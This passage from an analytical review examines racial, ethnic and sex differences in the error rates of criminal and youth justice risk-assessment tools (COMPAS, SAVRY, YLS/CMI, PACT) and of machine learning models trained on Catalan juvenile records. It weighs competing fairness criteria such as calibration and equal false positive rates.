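If the gap came from a flaw in COMPAS, another model trained on the same records should have a smaller gap. Farič and Bratko tested this in *Machine bias* (2025), using ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants. They trained three versions of a standard statistical model (logistic regression) and a simple decision tree, each on 80% of the records, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

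All four models were right about 67% of the time, compared with 53% for always predicting no rearrest. The FPR ranged from 29% to 35% for Black defendants and from 15% to 20% for white ones. Two of the models used only age and the number of previous offences. Adding race to one model barely changed its FPRs, which were 31% for Black defendants and 15% for white ones with race, and 29% and 15% without it. In earlier research that Farič and Bratko compare with their own, people who predicted rearrest without knowing a defendant's race also had unequal FPRs, 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones.

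Farič and Bratko conclude that critics may have wrongly vilified COMPAS, and that the pattern reflects the data and the society that produced them, including racial disparities in arrests and sentencing. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows that the gap doesn't depend on Northpointe's formula. But with recorded base rates of 51% and 39%, any reasonably calibrated model would probably have a gap, whatever the reason for the difference in base rates, and the experiment didn't test possible reasons.

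In the pretrial example mentioned earlier, Corbett-Davies and Goel trained a model on the Broward data to predict arrest for a violent offence, which was recorded for 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants. If a court detained everyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more, the FPR would be much higher for Black defendants, even though the model's AUC was slightly higher for them (0.76 versus 0.75).

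Worse information about a group can lower its false positive rate (FPR), so a high rate doesn't have to mean that the tool has poor information about that group. Researchers tested this by making the information on Black defendants worse. They merged low-risk defendants with high-risk ones, gave everyone in the merged group its average risk, and repeated this with larger and larger groups. The scores stayed calibrated but bunched around the overall average of 21%. That is below the 25% threshold for detention, so fewer people crossed it and the FPR fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. By then, the Black defendants whom the court would detain were no longer the riskiest ones, and the researchers called them "simply unlucky".

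An agency could meet a demand for equal false positive rates by making its tool worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk members of one group. Similarly, a low false positive rate in a group of young people may mean only that the tool gives nearly all of them a middling score.

### The case for a single standard

Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think false positive rates should be equal. In their view, a fair rule holds everyone to the same risk threshold. If preventing an offence does 2.5 times as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 1/2.5, or 40%. In the example above, a young person with a 41% risk gets the label in either group, and one with a 39% risk does not.

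A group's false positive rate depends partly on how many of its members are far above or far below the threshold, so it doesn't measure whether the same standard applies to each group. Groups with different base rates will nearly always differ in how many people are far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality because the rate averages over people away from the margin, which is the point where the decision could go either way.

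Equalising the rates means giving up the single standard. With the Broward model, the least harmful way to do it is to detain Black defendants at a risk of 31% or more and white defendants at 17% or more. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order would close the gap, and it fits the discussion that follows.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this would hurt both communities, because white defendants would be detained needlessly and, since most violent crime happens between people who know each other, Black communities would suffer more of the crime that detention could have prevented. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, had already found that such trade-offs can be large in the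 Broward data.

This argument assumes that 25% was the right threshold for both groups. If detention does more damage in one group, the right threshold for that group is higher, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this might justify different thresholds. The argument also assumes that recorded arrests are a fair measure of offending, which is doubtful, particularly for minor offences.

A second objection to the FPR is that it depends on who gets assessed. Suppose police start referring an extra 500 young people from group B for trivial misbehaviour. The tool flags none of them, and none of them reoffends. B's FPR falls from 261 in 540 (48%) to 261 in 1,040 (25%), close to A's 20%. The tool has wrongly flagged as many young people as before, and 500 more now have a case with the authorities. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example about drug enforcement. Conversely, a diversion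 scheme that keeps low-risk young people out of the system would raise the FPR among those who remain.

The philosopher Robert Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that unequal false positive rates are not a kind of unfairness. He imagines a teacher marking essays from two classes. In class 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In class 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, 80% of the Bs she gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in class 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in class 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the students who deserved an A in class 1 got a B, compared with 40% in class 2.

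A student in class 2 who deserved an A complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student in class 1 who deserved one. Long replies that the student has no reason to wish he had been in class 1, because the teacher would have marked the same essay the same way. The student can still complain about the mistake itself. But Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint about how the groups were treated.

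The reply works because the teacher looks only at the essay, which would have been the same in either class. A risk tool uses information such as previous arrests, school exclusions and delinquent friends. If a young person would have had fewer recorded arrests for the same behaviour in a different neighbourhood, he has a reason to prefer the other group. But that complaint is about the tool's inputs, and the FPR doesn't measure that problem well.

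Long also claims that a calibrated tool with one threshold must have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. This is usually true, but not always, because it depends on how risk is spread within each group. The degraded scores for Black defendants were calibrated and the threshold was 25% for everyone, yet the false positive rates were equal even though the base rates differed.

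His most useful argument for youth justice is that the harm of a false positive depends on what the flag leads to. If officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, a false positive would be someone who got money without needing it, and Black defendants would get more of these mistaken payments. Equalising the FPR would mean making it harder for Black defendants to qualify. Similarly, a high-risk label from a youth tool might get one young person a place in family therapy and send another to a locked facility, and a higher FPR is a burden only in the second case.

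### The case that the gap still matters

Even so, in the example, 48% of the young people in group B who would have stayed out of trouble get the high-risk label, compared with 20% in group A. If the label leads to punishment, young people in group B are punished more without having done anything more to deserve it.

Chouldechova puts a figure on this burden. Suppose that everyone with the label gets a penalty t_max and everyone else gets t_min. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is:

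(t_max − t_min) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If the label meant 180 days in a facility and everyone else stayed at home, non-reoffenders in group A would spend an average of 36 days there, and those in group B would spend 87. Reoffenders in group B would also spend longer there than those in group A, an average of 137 days against 83. Chouldechova calls this disparate impact, meaning that a policy disproportionately harms one group even if nobody intends it.

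She also simulated sentencing the Broward defendants under Pennsylvania's ranges, with higher scores leading to longer sentences. Black defendants got longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, except in the most serious class of charge, which had few cases. Longer criminal records didn't fully explain the difference. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. This doesn't prove that COMPAS exaggerates Black defendants' risk, since people who match on those four factors can differ in others that predict rearrest.

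Long argues that people who would not reoffend need not all face the same chance of detention. He thinks the intuition that they should comes from cases where we know who is equally entitled to something. For example, if 150 people are equally entitled to go on a trip with room for 120, a fair lottery gives each the same one-in-five chance of missing out. But a court doesn't know which defendants would not reoffend. It knows only their risk, and it can treat people with the same risk alike.

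Long asks whether the rule treats any individual worse because of their group, while Chouldechova asks how the rule's harms are distributed among people who turned out not to deserve them. A policy can pass Long's test even if most of the people it mistakenly detains come from one community, so a legislator deciding whether to adopt it has good reason to consider both questions.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a position between the two. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. She holds that an unequal ratio does not itself amount to unfairness but is an important reason to suspect it. For COMPAS, the table gives 1.5 false positives per false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white ones. In the youth example, the ratios are 2.4 in group B and 0.8 in group A. The youth ratios differ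 only because of the base rates, since the threshold is 40% risk for both groups, so they don't show that the agency cared less about wrongly detaining young people from B. This is consistent with Hellman's claim, because an unequal ratio is still a good reason to investigate, as long as the investigation also checks calibration and thresholds. She adds that more accurate algorithms would reduce the problem, and that US law is less of an obstacle to using race for that purpose than many people assume.

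Ben Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, takes the theorem as a reason to question risk assessment itself. He reads it as a conflict between formal equality, which means applying the same rule to everyone, and substantive equality, which also takes account of the unequal conditions in which people live. If past discrimination has helped to raise one group's arrest rate, a single standard of risk will turn that disadvantage into more detention. On this reading, adjusting the scores doesn't solve the problem, and the remedy is to detain fewer people and change the conditions. Long doesn't claim that a single threshold makes detention just, and he thinks it would probably be fairest to abolish most pretrial detention.

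Green also points out that officials have a lot of freedom in choosing the threshold. Applying the same threshold to everyone is therefore defensible only if the threshold itself is set at a defensible level. In some adult tools, the highest risk category corresponds to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8%. After several people released in New Jersey were rearrested, the state changed its tool's recommendations so that everyone charged with certain gun offences would be detained, whatever their predicted risk.

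The right threshold for placement depends on how much harm a mistaken placement does. Long concedes that false positives may do more damage where they are concentrated, because locking up many harmless people may harm their community as well as each of them. He also thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. Either would justify a higher threshold for the group concerned, because of the greater harm rather than the unequal rates themselves. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, similarly argues that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

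Comparing groups also misses complaints that don't depend on how anyone else was treated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes these non-comparative complaints from comparative ones. The 136 young people whom the tool wrongly flags in group A have a non-comparative complaint, and it would be no weaker if the tool also wrongly flagged 136 in group B.

A change that addresses one of the two kinds of complaint can worsen the other. If the agency in the example raised its threshold from 40% to 60% risk, the number of non-reoffenders it flags would fall from 136 to 18 in group A and from 261 to 69 in group B. But B's FPR would be almost five times A's instead of 2.4 times, so an auditor who looked only at that ratio would report that the tool had become less fair. The agency would also flag far fewer reoffenders, 37 of the 320 in group A and 160 of the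 460 in group B.

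## Which young people do existing tools misjudge?

Researchers have tested the main youth tools separately in each of several racial and ethnic groups, and usually find that a tool predicts reoffending in every group. Few of them publish false positive rates. In the samples with enough published detail to calculate them, Indigenous and Black young people who did not reoffend were somewhat more likely to be labelled high-risk than white young people who did not reoffend, but the gaps were much smaller than in the COMPAS data. Some studies also suggest that tools underestimate how often Black boys reoffend, as measured by official records.

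### Indigenous young people

The most detailed figures come from Canada, where Indigenous people make up about 8% of the young population but 48% of young people admitted to custody. *Predictive Validity of the SAVRY With Indigenous and Caucasian Female and Male Adolescents* (Muir, Viljoen and colleagues, 2020) covered 744 young people in one province, 299 Indigenous and 445 white. Probation officers completed the SAVRY as part of their normal work and used it to plan services, not to decide sentences. The researchers then tracked new charges for an average of two years.

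Indigenous young people scored higher when the researchers added up the 24 risk factors, for a maximum of 48. Indigenous girls averaged 26.6 and white girls 19.7, while Indigenous boys averaged 22.4 and white boys 18.3. Indigenous young people were also more likely to face a new charge for violence. The AUCs of the officers' summary ratings did not differ significantly between Indigenous and white young people of either sex.

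Muir and colleagues expected more false positives among Indigenous young people, because officers might rely on stereotypes. They report the opposite, with rates of 72% for white girls and 67% for white boys, compared with 48% for Indigenous girls and 49% for Indigenous boys. But these rates are the share of high-risk ratings that were false positives (100% minus the PPV), not FPRs. The FPRs calculated from the same data are higher for Indigenous young people.

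| Violence ratings and new violent charges | Indigenous girls | White girls | Indigenous boys | White boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 31 of 80 | 18 of 88 | 61 of 219 | 73 of 357 |
| Rated high risk, no violent charge | 15 | 13 | 30 | 49 |
| All with no violent charge | 60 | 77 | 156 | 298 |
| Base rate | 25% | 13% | 29% | 17% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| PPV | 52% | 28% | 51% | 33% |
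| FPR | 25% | 17% | 19% | 16% |
| FNR | 20% | 55% | 51% | 59% |

In these rates, a moderate rating counts as not high risk. Muir and colleagues instead leave out everyone with a moderate rating, which gives FPRs of 54% for Indigenous girls and 28% for white girls, and 32% for Indigenous boys and 27% for white boys. The groups are small either way. With both sexes combined and moderate ratings included, the officers wrongly flagged 45 of 216 Indigenous young people (21%) and 62 of 375 white ones (17%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

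Chouldechova's equation shows why the boys' false positive rates are so close. The higher base rate alone would double the rate for Indigenous boys, but flags for them were correct much more often, which cuts it back by half. The officers also flagged a slightly larger share of the Indigenous boys who went on to face violent charges, which accounts for the remaining gap.

The high-risk label therefore meant different things in the two groups. About half of the Indigenous young people labelled high risk faced a new violent charge, compared with about a third of the white young people given that label. If charges are a fair measure of violence, the officers were applying a lower threshold to white young people. Muir and colleagues point out that police and probation officers may instead watch Indigenous young people more closely and so charge them more often.

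Similar ranking also doesn't show whether the higher scores are deserved. Before the study, the team consulted 26 professionals who had worked with Indigenous young people, 20 of them Indigenous. Most (73%) thought that the SAVRY records whether a risk factor is present but not why. For example, a boy may distrust schools because his parents were forced into a residential school, and his assessor may then give him a high rating for low commitment to school. In 2018, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the federal prison service had broken the law by using tools on Indigenous prisoners without enough evidence that the tools were valid for them.

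Australian studies report AUCs but give less information about errors. In Dellar, Roberts and colleagues (2023), *Validation of the YLS/CMI on an Australian Juvenile Offending Population*, the AUC was 0.65 for Indigenous and 0.66 for non-Indigenous young people in Western Australia, although the groups' scores and reoffending rates differed. The researchers followed 921 young people for at least two years, and 75% reoffended. At that base rate, high-risk labels assigned at random would be right three times out of four, and only about 230 people in the sample could have been false positives.

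Palo Alto University's *YLS/CMI cross-cultural validity uncertain for low-risk Indigenous youth* summarises a smaller study, of 207 young people in custody in Victoria, that had a wider gap. Muir and colleagues give its AUCs for any reoffending as 0.67 (not statistically significant) for Indigenous young people and 0.79 for white young people.

### Asian Canadians

*Predictive Validity of the SAVRY among a Sample of Asian Canadian Youth on Probation* (Li, Viljoen and colleagues, 2020) compared the same 445 white young people with 56 of East or Southeast Asian descent and 72 of South Asian descent. So few Asian Canadians were on probation that the researchers had to search a later list of cases by surname and then check each file.

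The officers gave East and Southeast Asian Canadians an average risk total of 14.2 and South Asian Canadians 15.1, compared with 18.6 for white Canadians. Yet the shares with any new charge (34%, 29% and 38%, respectively) did not differ significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that officers may sometimes rate Asian Canadians too low because of a stereotype that they are hard-working and law-abiding.

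That is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Samples of 56 and 72 are too small to show that the reoffending rates were equal, and the groups rated lower did reoffend less often. The Asian Canadians also had fewer previous convictions, with averages of 2.0 and 1.6 compared with 3.4, so a good assessor would have rated many of them lower. Low ratings for violence were nearly always right, as only one of the 44 Asian Canadians who got one later faced a violent charge.

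The ratings for non-violent offending give more reason for concern about South Asian Canadians. Of the 72, officers rated only nine high risk, but 21 later faced a non-violent charge. Officers had rated five of those 21 high risk, so the FNR was 76%, compared with 56% for white Canadians. The FPR was lower, at 8% compared with 12%. The same ratings worked unusually well for East and Southeast Asian Canadians, with an AUC of 0.87, significantly higher than for white Canadians (0.71) or South Asian Canadians (0.64).

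The SAVRY doesn't do this well for minority groups everywhere. In an Australian study of young men in detention, it did no better than chance for a mixed group of African, Asian, Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander descent. Li and colleagues cite the study, and Palo Alto University's *Predictive Validity of the SAVRY Differs Across Ethnic Subgroups* discusses it.

### Black and white young people

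Kitzmiller (2022), in *Improving Juvenile Risk Assessment Measurement Models*, published one of the few sets of false positive rates by race. The study used YLS/CMI assessments of 559 young people under the supervision of a US county juvenile court for the first time. Reoffending meant a new petition (a formal charge filed with the court) within two years, and 63% of Black and 40% of white young people reoffended. The AUC was 0.65 for Black and 0.56 for white young people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

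Kitzmiller gives a false positive rate of 71% for Black young people and 1% for white ones, and concludes that the tool overpredicts reoffending among young people of colour. However, these two rates can't come from the same cutoff. Black young people scored 17.6 on average and white ones 14.1. The cutoff would have to be 17 or lower to flag 71% of the Black non-reoffenders, but a cutoff of 17 would flag about a third of the white group.

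The most likely explanation is that the analysis fitted a separate statistical model to each group and flagged everyone whose predicted chance of reoffending was above 50%. A weak model used this way flags nearly everybody in a group where 63% reoffend and almost nobody in a group where 40% do. A court that used one set of cutoffs for everyone would get very different results.

Kitzmiller also reports the average and spread of each group's scores and its AUC, so we can roughly estimate the effect of a shared cutoff. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders are each normally distributed, a cutoff of 15 gives a false positive rate of about 55% for Black young people and 44% for white ones. A cutoff of 20, where the high band starts for boys in Singapore, gives about 26% and 16%. The tool would still wrongly flag Black young people more often, but far less than 71 times as often.

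In other samples, the YLS/CMI seems to underpredict recorded reoffending among Black boys. Campbell, Papp and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Assessment and Juvenile Justice*, found that Black and white young people had the same average score but Black boys were more likely to reoffend. The link between score and reoffending also differed by race, most clearly among boys.

We can't tell from this which group had the higher false positive rate. If reoffenders outscored non-reoffenders by the same margin in both groups, Black non-reoffenders would have had lower scores than white ones, and so a lower false positive rate, because more Black youths reoffended but the two groups had the same average score. But the tool was slightly worse at distinguishing Black reoffenders from Black non-reoffenders, which pushes the Black false positive rate up.

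Studies of the Ohio tools have mixed results. McCafferty (2018), in *Unjust Disparities*, studied about 2,600 young people and found that the disposition tool predicted reoffending similarly for Black and white young people. It made slightly more errors for Black young people, though McCafferty thinks the study's methods may explain this. Campbell, D'Amato and Papp (2020), in *Validation of the Ohio Youth Assessment System Dispositional Tool (OYAS-DIS)*, studied 4,383 young people with court petitions in one Midwestern county. The tool predicted reoffending in every group, but significantly better for white boys than for Black boys. In samples this large, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

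A third study, *Predictive validity and measurement invariance in juvenile risk assessment* (2021), tested the Ohio system on 680 young people in residential facilities in a western state, many of them white or Hispanic. It describes earlier research on racial and ethnic differences as limited and mixed.

The Florida study, *Predictive Bias in Juvenile Risk Assessment* (2022), used statewide records of young people who finished probation between 2007 and 2014. The PACT's predictive parity was similar across groups defined by both sex and race or ethnicity. The tool was calibrated when the researchers compared each higher risk level with low risk, but not consistently in other comparisons. Black and Hispanic boys had the highest rearrest rates and the highest rate of errors in which the tool scored someone as low risk and police then rearrested him.

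This finding could refer to either of two rates. One is the share of boys scored as low risk whom police rearrested, which tends to be higher in any group with a higher base rate. The other is the FNR, the share of rearrested boys whom the tool had scored as low risk. A higher FNR would be more surprising, because a group with a higher base rate usually has more high scorers. It would also lower the group's FPR, by Chouldechova's equation. Both rates measure underestimation, so the Florida results don't suggest that the PACT exaggerates the risk of Black and Hispanic boys.

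Evidence on the SAVRY is more reassuring. Perrault, Vincent and Guy (2017) tested the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI using assessments that probation officers completed in the field. According to Li and colleagues, the SAVRY predicted any reoffending and non-violent reoffending about equally well for Black and white young people. *The structured assessment of violence risk in youth demonstrates measurement invariance* (Cohn, Perrault and colleagues, 2024) compared how the tool measures risk in the two groups. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying risk tend to get the same ratings, whichever group they belong to, but a tool with this property can still have unequal FPRs.

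Since SAVRY assessors use their own judgement, the race of the assessor might also matter. *Probation Officer Assessments of Risk When the Youth Look Different* (Vincent, Munoz and Perrault, 2021) studied 137 officers and 1,308 young people, mostly Black or white, in five US states. Officers gave similar average ratings to young people of their own race and of other races. High risk ratings on five factors, including school achievement and low empathy, raised the overall risk level slightly more for young people of the officer's own race, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Among the 1,216 young people followed for about a year, the ratings predicted reoffending equally well whether or not the officer was of the same race.

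### Girls

Most tools were developed mainly on boys, so researchers worry that they work less well for girls. In Kitzmiller's sample, the AUC was 0.59 for girls and 0.67 for boys, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kitzmiller reports a false positive rate of 22% for girls and 51% for boys, and concludes that the tool underpredicts reoffending by girls.

These rates have the same flaw as the ones by race. The FPR for the whole sample was 47%, and rates of 22% and 51% can't average to that when girls made up at least a third of the sample. Girls scored nearly as high as boys (15.7 and 16.5 on average), but 43% of them reoffended, compared with 57% of boys, so if anything, the scores overstate girls' risk. With a shared cutoff of 20, the FPR would be about 24% for girls and 21% for boys.

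In the Canadian data, officers rated 39% of Indigenous girls as high risk for violence, compared with 28% of Indigenous boys, although the girls were slightly less likely to face a violent charge afterwards. Indigenous girls therefore had the highest FPR of the four groups. White girls and white boys had nearly the same FPR. These differences in FPR between girls and boys could each be due to chance, but they are in the same direction as the COMPAS results, where women reoffended less often than men with the same score. The AUC for white girls in Canada is especially uncertain, because only 11 of them faced a violent charge.

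### Where the error rates are missing

The table lists the groups in the order given in the second column. A dash means the study's abstract or published summary gives no figure.

| Study | Tool and groups | Follow-up | Base rate | AUC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and colleagues | SAVRY: 299 Indigenous, 445 white (Canada) | 2 years on average | 28%, 16% (violence) | Girls 0.76, 0.65; boys 0.68, 0.66 | 21%, 17% | 43%, 59% |
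| Li and colleagues | SAVRY: 56 East or Southeast Asian, 72 South Asian, 445 white (Canada) | 2 years on average | 11%, 17%, 16% (violence) | 0.72, 0.78, 0.66 | 12%, 18%, 17% | 50%, 42%, 59% |
| Kitzmiller | YLS/CMI: Black, white (559 in all, including other groups) | 2 years | 63%, 40% | 0.65, 0.56 | About 26%, 16% (estimated, cutoff of 20) | About 54%, 78% (estimated, cutoff of 20) |
| Dellar and colleagues | YLS/CMI: Indigenous, non-Indigenous (921 in all, Australia) | At least 2 years | 75% overall | 0.65, 0.66 | – | – |
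| Campbell, Papp and colleagues | YLS/CMI: Black, white | – | Higher for Black boys | – | – | – |
| Perrault, Vincent and Guy | SAVRY and YLS/CMI: Black, white | – | – | No significant difference (SAVRY) | – | – |
| McCafferty | Ohio: Black, white (about 2,600 in all) | – | – | Similar prediction | – | – |
| Campbell, D'Amato and Papp | Ohio: 4,383 by race and sex | – | – | Better prediction for white boys than Black boys | – | – |
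| *Predictive validity and measurement invariance* | Ohio: 680 in facilities, many white or Hispanic | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Predictive Bias in Juvenile Risk Assessment* | PACT: by sex and race or ethnicity (Florida) | – | Highest for Black and Hispanic boys | – | – | – |

The Canadian false positive and false negative rates are based on the number of young people whom officers rated high risk, with moderate ratings treated as not high risk. They can't be compared directly with the estimates for Kitzmiller's sample, because the Canadian base rates cover only violence.

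### Are young people of colour more often wrongly labelled high risk?

*Recommendations for Addressing Racial Bias in Risk and Needs Assessment* (2020), published by the US research organisation Child Trends, states that research finds tools are more likely to misclassify young people of colour as high risk than white young people. The online summary names no study to support this.

Some of the largest gaps cited for this claim come from studies of adults. Archambault, in *Race and Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, reviewed validation studies and concluded that most found more false positives among minorities. Examples include COMPAS and the LSI-R, a widely used checklist for adult offenders. In one LSI-R study of 1,000 men, the tool rated 52% of Black offenders too high, compared with 8% of white offenders and none of the Hispanic offenders. In another, the figures were 12%, 9% and 8%. Because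 results for the same adult tool differ this much, neither study is a good guide to a youth tool.

Studies sometimes also treat a larger share of high-risk labels as a larger share of errors. Butcher and Kretschmar report on JJIE that, among young people with behavioural health problems, tools labelled a significantly larger share of Black than white young people as high risk. They describe this as preliminary evidence. Researchers would have to follow the young people up and count who reoffended to know whether the extra labels were mistakes.

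For youth tools, the Child Trends statement is plausible if it refers to the FPR, but the evidence is thin. The Canadian gap between Indigenous and white young people could be due to chance, and the gap in Kitzmiller's sample is an estimate. The statement is harder to defend if it means that the tools exaggerate the risk that young people of colour will have a new recorded offence. In Canada, Indigenous young people rated high-risk were charged with violence more often than white young people with the same rating, and in Campbell, Papp and colleagues' sample, Black boys reoffended more often than their scores would suggest. Asian Canadians don't fit the statement in either sense, since their FPRs were close to those of white Canadians or lower.

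## What happened when machine learning was tried on young offenders' records?

A checklist such as the YLS/CMI gives every item the same weight, and the SAVRY leaves the final rating to an assessor. A machine learning model instead learns from past cases how much weight to give each piece of information. The most detailed published comparison of how such models treat different groups used young people's records from Catalonia, Spain. The models ranked young people by risk slightly better than the SAVRY did, but among those who did not reoffend, they wrongly flagged foreigners almost twice as often as Spaniards.

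### The Catalan records

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) uses the records of 4,753 young people who offended at ages 12 to 17 and finished a sentence in the Catalan juvenile justice system in 2010. The comparison of tools covers only the 855 who had a SAVRY assessment, and they posed a higher risk of violence on average than the rest. The assessments took place towards the end of each sentence, so they could not affect it. By the end of 2015, 321 of the 855 (38%) had a recorded new offence.

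Reoffending rates differed widely between groups. The counts here are calculated from the percentages in the study. "Maghrebi" refers to young people from north-west African countries such as Morocco.

| Group | Young people | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 524 | 168 (32%) | 356 |
| Foreign | 331 | 153 (46%) | 178 |
| Latin American (included in foreign) | 155 | 69 (45%) | 86 |
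| Maghrebi (included in foreign) | 127 | 70 (55%) | 57 |
| Male | 747 | 299 (40%) | 448 |
| Female | 108 | 22 (20%) | 86 |

The researchers trained seven kinds of model. Each model used the SAVRY ratings, background facts (such as sex, nationality, age, province, criminal record and details of the sentence), or both. They split the records into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and rotated the parts until every young person had a prediction. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits. Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism*, reran the experiment on the same 855 people and tried two ways of shrinking the gaps between groups.

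The table gives the AUCs for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. The last two columns show the results of each of the two repairs, applied here to nationality.

| Method | Information used | AUC, 2019 | AUC, 2020 | Equalised base rates | "Fair representations" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of SAVRY risk factors | SAVRY | 0.64 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Assessor's summary rating | SAVRY | 0.66 | 0.66 | – | – |
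| Logistic regression | SAVRY ratings | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | – |
| Logistic regression | Background facts | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Both | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, and the highest AUC in either study was 0.73. An increase in AUC from 0.66 to 0.72 means the model ranks about six more pairs in every 100 correctly than the assessors did.

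This modest gain probably overstates what a court would get. The SAVRY is designed to forecast violence, while the researchers trained the models to predict any reoffending, the outcome they were testing. The models also used some background facts that a court wouldn't have when choosing a sentence, such as how long the sentence lasted. Another strong predictor was the year of the offence. Everyone in the data finished a sentence in 2010, so a recent offence meant a quick path from offence to release. Of the reoffenders, 48% had offended in 2009 or 2010, compared with 26% of the others. A model that learned a rule about offences in 2009 can't apply it to someone released in 2020.

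### How the researchers set the threshold

The models produce probabilities, so the researchers had to choose a threshold for the high-risk label. In each round, they used a tenth of the training records, or about 77 young people, to find the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders flagged and the share of non-reoffenders not flagged. For the assessors' ratings, only "high" counted as a flag.

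Balanced accuracy gives more weight to missing a reoffender than to falsely flagging a non-reoffender in this sample. With 321 reoffenders and 534 non-reoffenders, catching one more reoffender raises balanced accuracy as much as sparing 1.7 non-reoffenders a false flag. That ratio depends on the make-up of the sample and not on how much harm a placement does, so an agency would have no reason to adopt it.

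### Which young people the models wrongly flagged

At these thresholds, the models wrongly flagged foreigners almost twice as often as Spaniards, and they missed fewer of the foreigners who reoffended than of the Spaniards who did. The gap between the sexes was wider. Miron and colleagues found that logistic regression using background facts wrongly flagged boys three or four times as often as girls. Both gaps shrank when the researchers added the SAVRY ratings to the background facts.

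A model can produce gaps this large without exaggerating anyone's recorded risk. The calibrated tool in the earlier example had an AUC of 0.70 and base rates of 32% and 46%, almost exactly the Catalan figures for Spaniards and foreigners. Calibrated scores give the highest balanced accuracy when the threshold equals the overall reoffending rate, here 37.5%. At that threshold, the tool would have FPRs of 24% and 54%, a ratio of 2.2. With the base rates for girls and boys, the FPRs would be 6% and 41%. The real models' ratios were smaller than either of these. However, neither study reports how often Spaniards and foreigners with the same predicted risk reoffended, so the models could be miscalibrated.

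The SAVRY did better on this comparison. Its total score and the assessors' ratings wrongly flagged foreigners and Spaniards at roughly similar rates. Tolan and colleagues counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range that comes from US law and has no legal force in Catalonia. They conclude that the SAVRY is generally fair and that the models tend to discriminate.

That conclusion depends on judging fairness by error rates. Foreigners scored only one point higher than Spaniards on the SAVRY total (16.3 against 15.3, out of 48). Reoffenders scored about four points higher than non-reoffenders, so a one-point gap would predict a reoffending rate only one or two percentage points higher. The actual gap between foreigners and Spaniards was 14 percentage points. Foreigners were therefore more likely to have a recorded new offence than Spaniards with the same SAVRY total. If the FPR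 were 40% and the hit rate 60% in both groups, a flag would be correct for 41% of the flagged Spaniards and 56% of the flagged foreigners.

The Canadian SAVRY data had the same pattern, with flags that were right more often for Indigenous young people than for white ones. Whether the SAVRY is fairer than the models in Catalonia therefore depends on whether we want equal error rates or equally reliable flags, and on whether the extra 14 points reflect more offending or more policing.

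Foreigners and Spaniards had such close SAVRY scores because differences on individual items partly cancelled out. Assessors rated foreigners higher on disrupted care in childhood, delinquent friends and previous violence, and Spaniards higher on attention problems, trouble managing anger and having a criminal parent.

Comparing all foreigners with all Spaniards also hides a difference within the foreign group. The SAVRY's error rates for Latin Americans were close to those for Spaniards. Its total score produced more false positives for Maghrebi young people than for Spaniards, and the assessors' ratings produced an even larger gap. The machine learning models' gap was larger for Maghrebi young people than for foreigners as a whole.

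### What drove the models' predictions

In the 2019 logistic regression that used both kinds of information, being Maghrebi raised the predicted probability of reoffending by about 15 percentage points and being Latin American by about 14, other factors being equal. Being female lowered it by about 20. The only SAVRY item among the ten strongest factors was the assessor's final rating. Miron and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to individual predictions in the 2020 models. Sex and foreign status contributed most in both the logistic regression and the neural network.

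They find this worrying because young people can't change their nationality, their age at the offence or their record. A boy can stop using drugs or go back to school, and a new SAVRY assessment would reflect that. A court that relied on such a model would give him little reason to make those changes.

Deleting nationality and sex from the data would not be enough to fix the unequal false positive rates. The models that used only SAVRY ratings included neither, yet their false positive gap for Maghrebi young people was still outside the acceptable range. Other information, such as previous arrests or a young person's friends, can differ between groups and so partly indicate nationality or sex.

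### Two attempted repairs

Miron and colleagues used the two repairs to find out where the gaps came from, and they don't recommend either as a solution.

The researchers first equalised the groups' reoffending rates in the training data by adding copies of some records. Bringing foreigners down to the Spaniards' rate of 32% would take about 146 extra records of foreigners who did not reoffend, all copied from the 178 real ones. Bringing girls up to the boys' rate of 40% would take about 35 extra records of girls who reoffended, copied from only 22.

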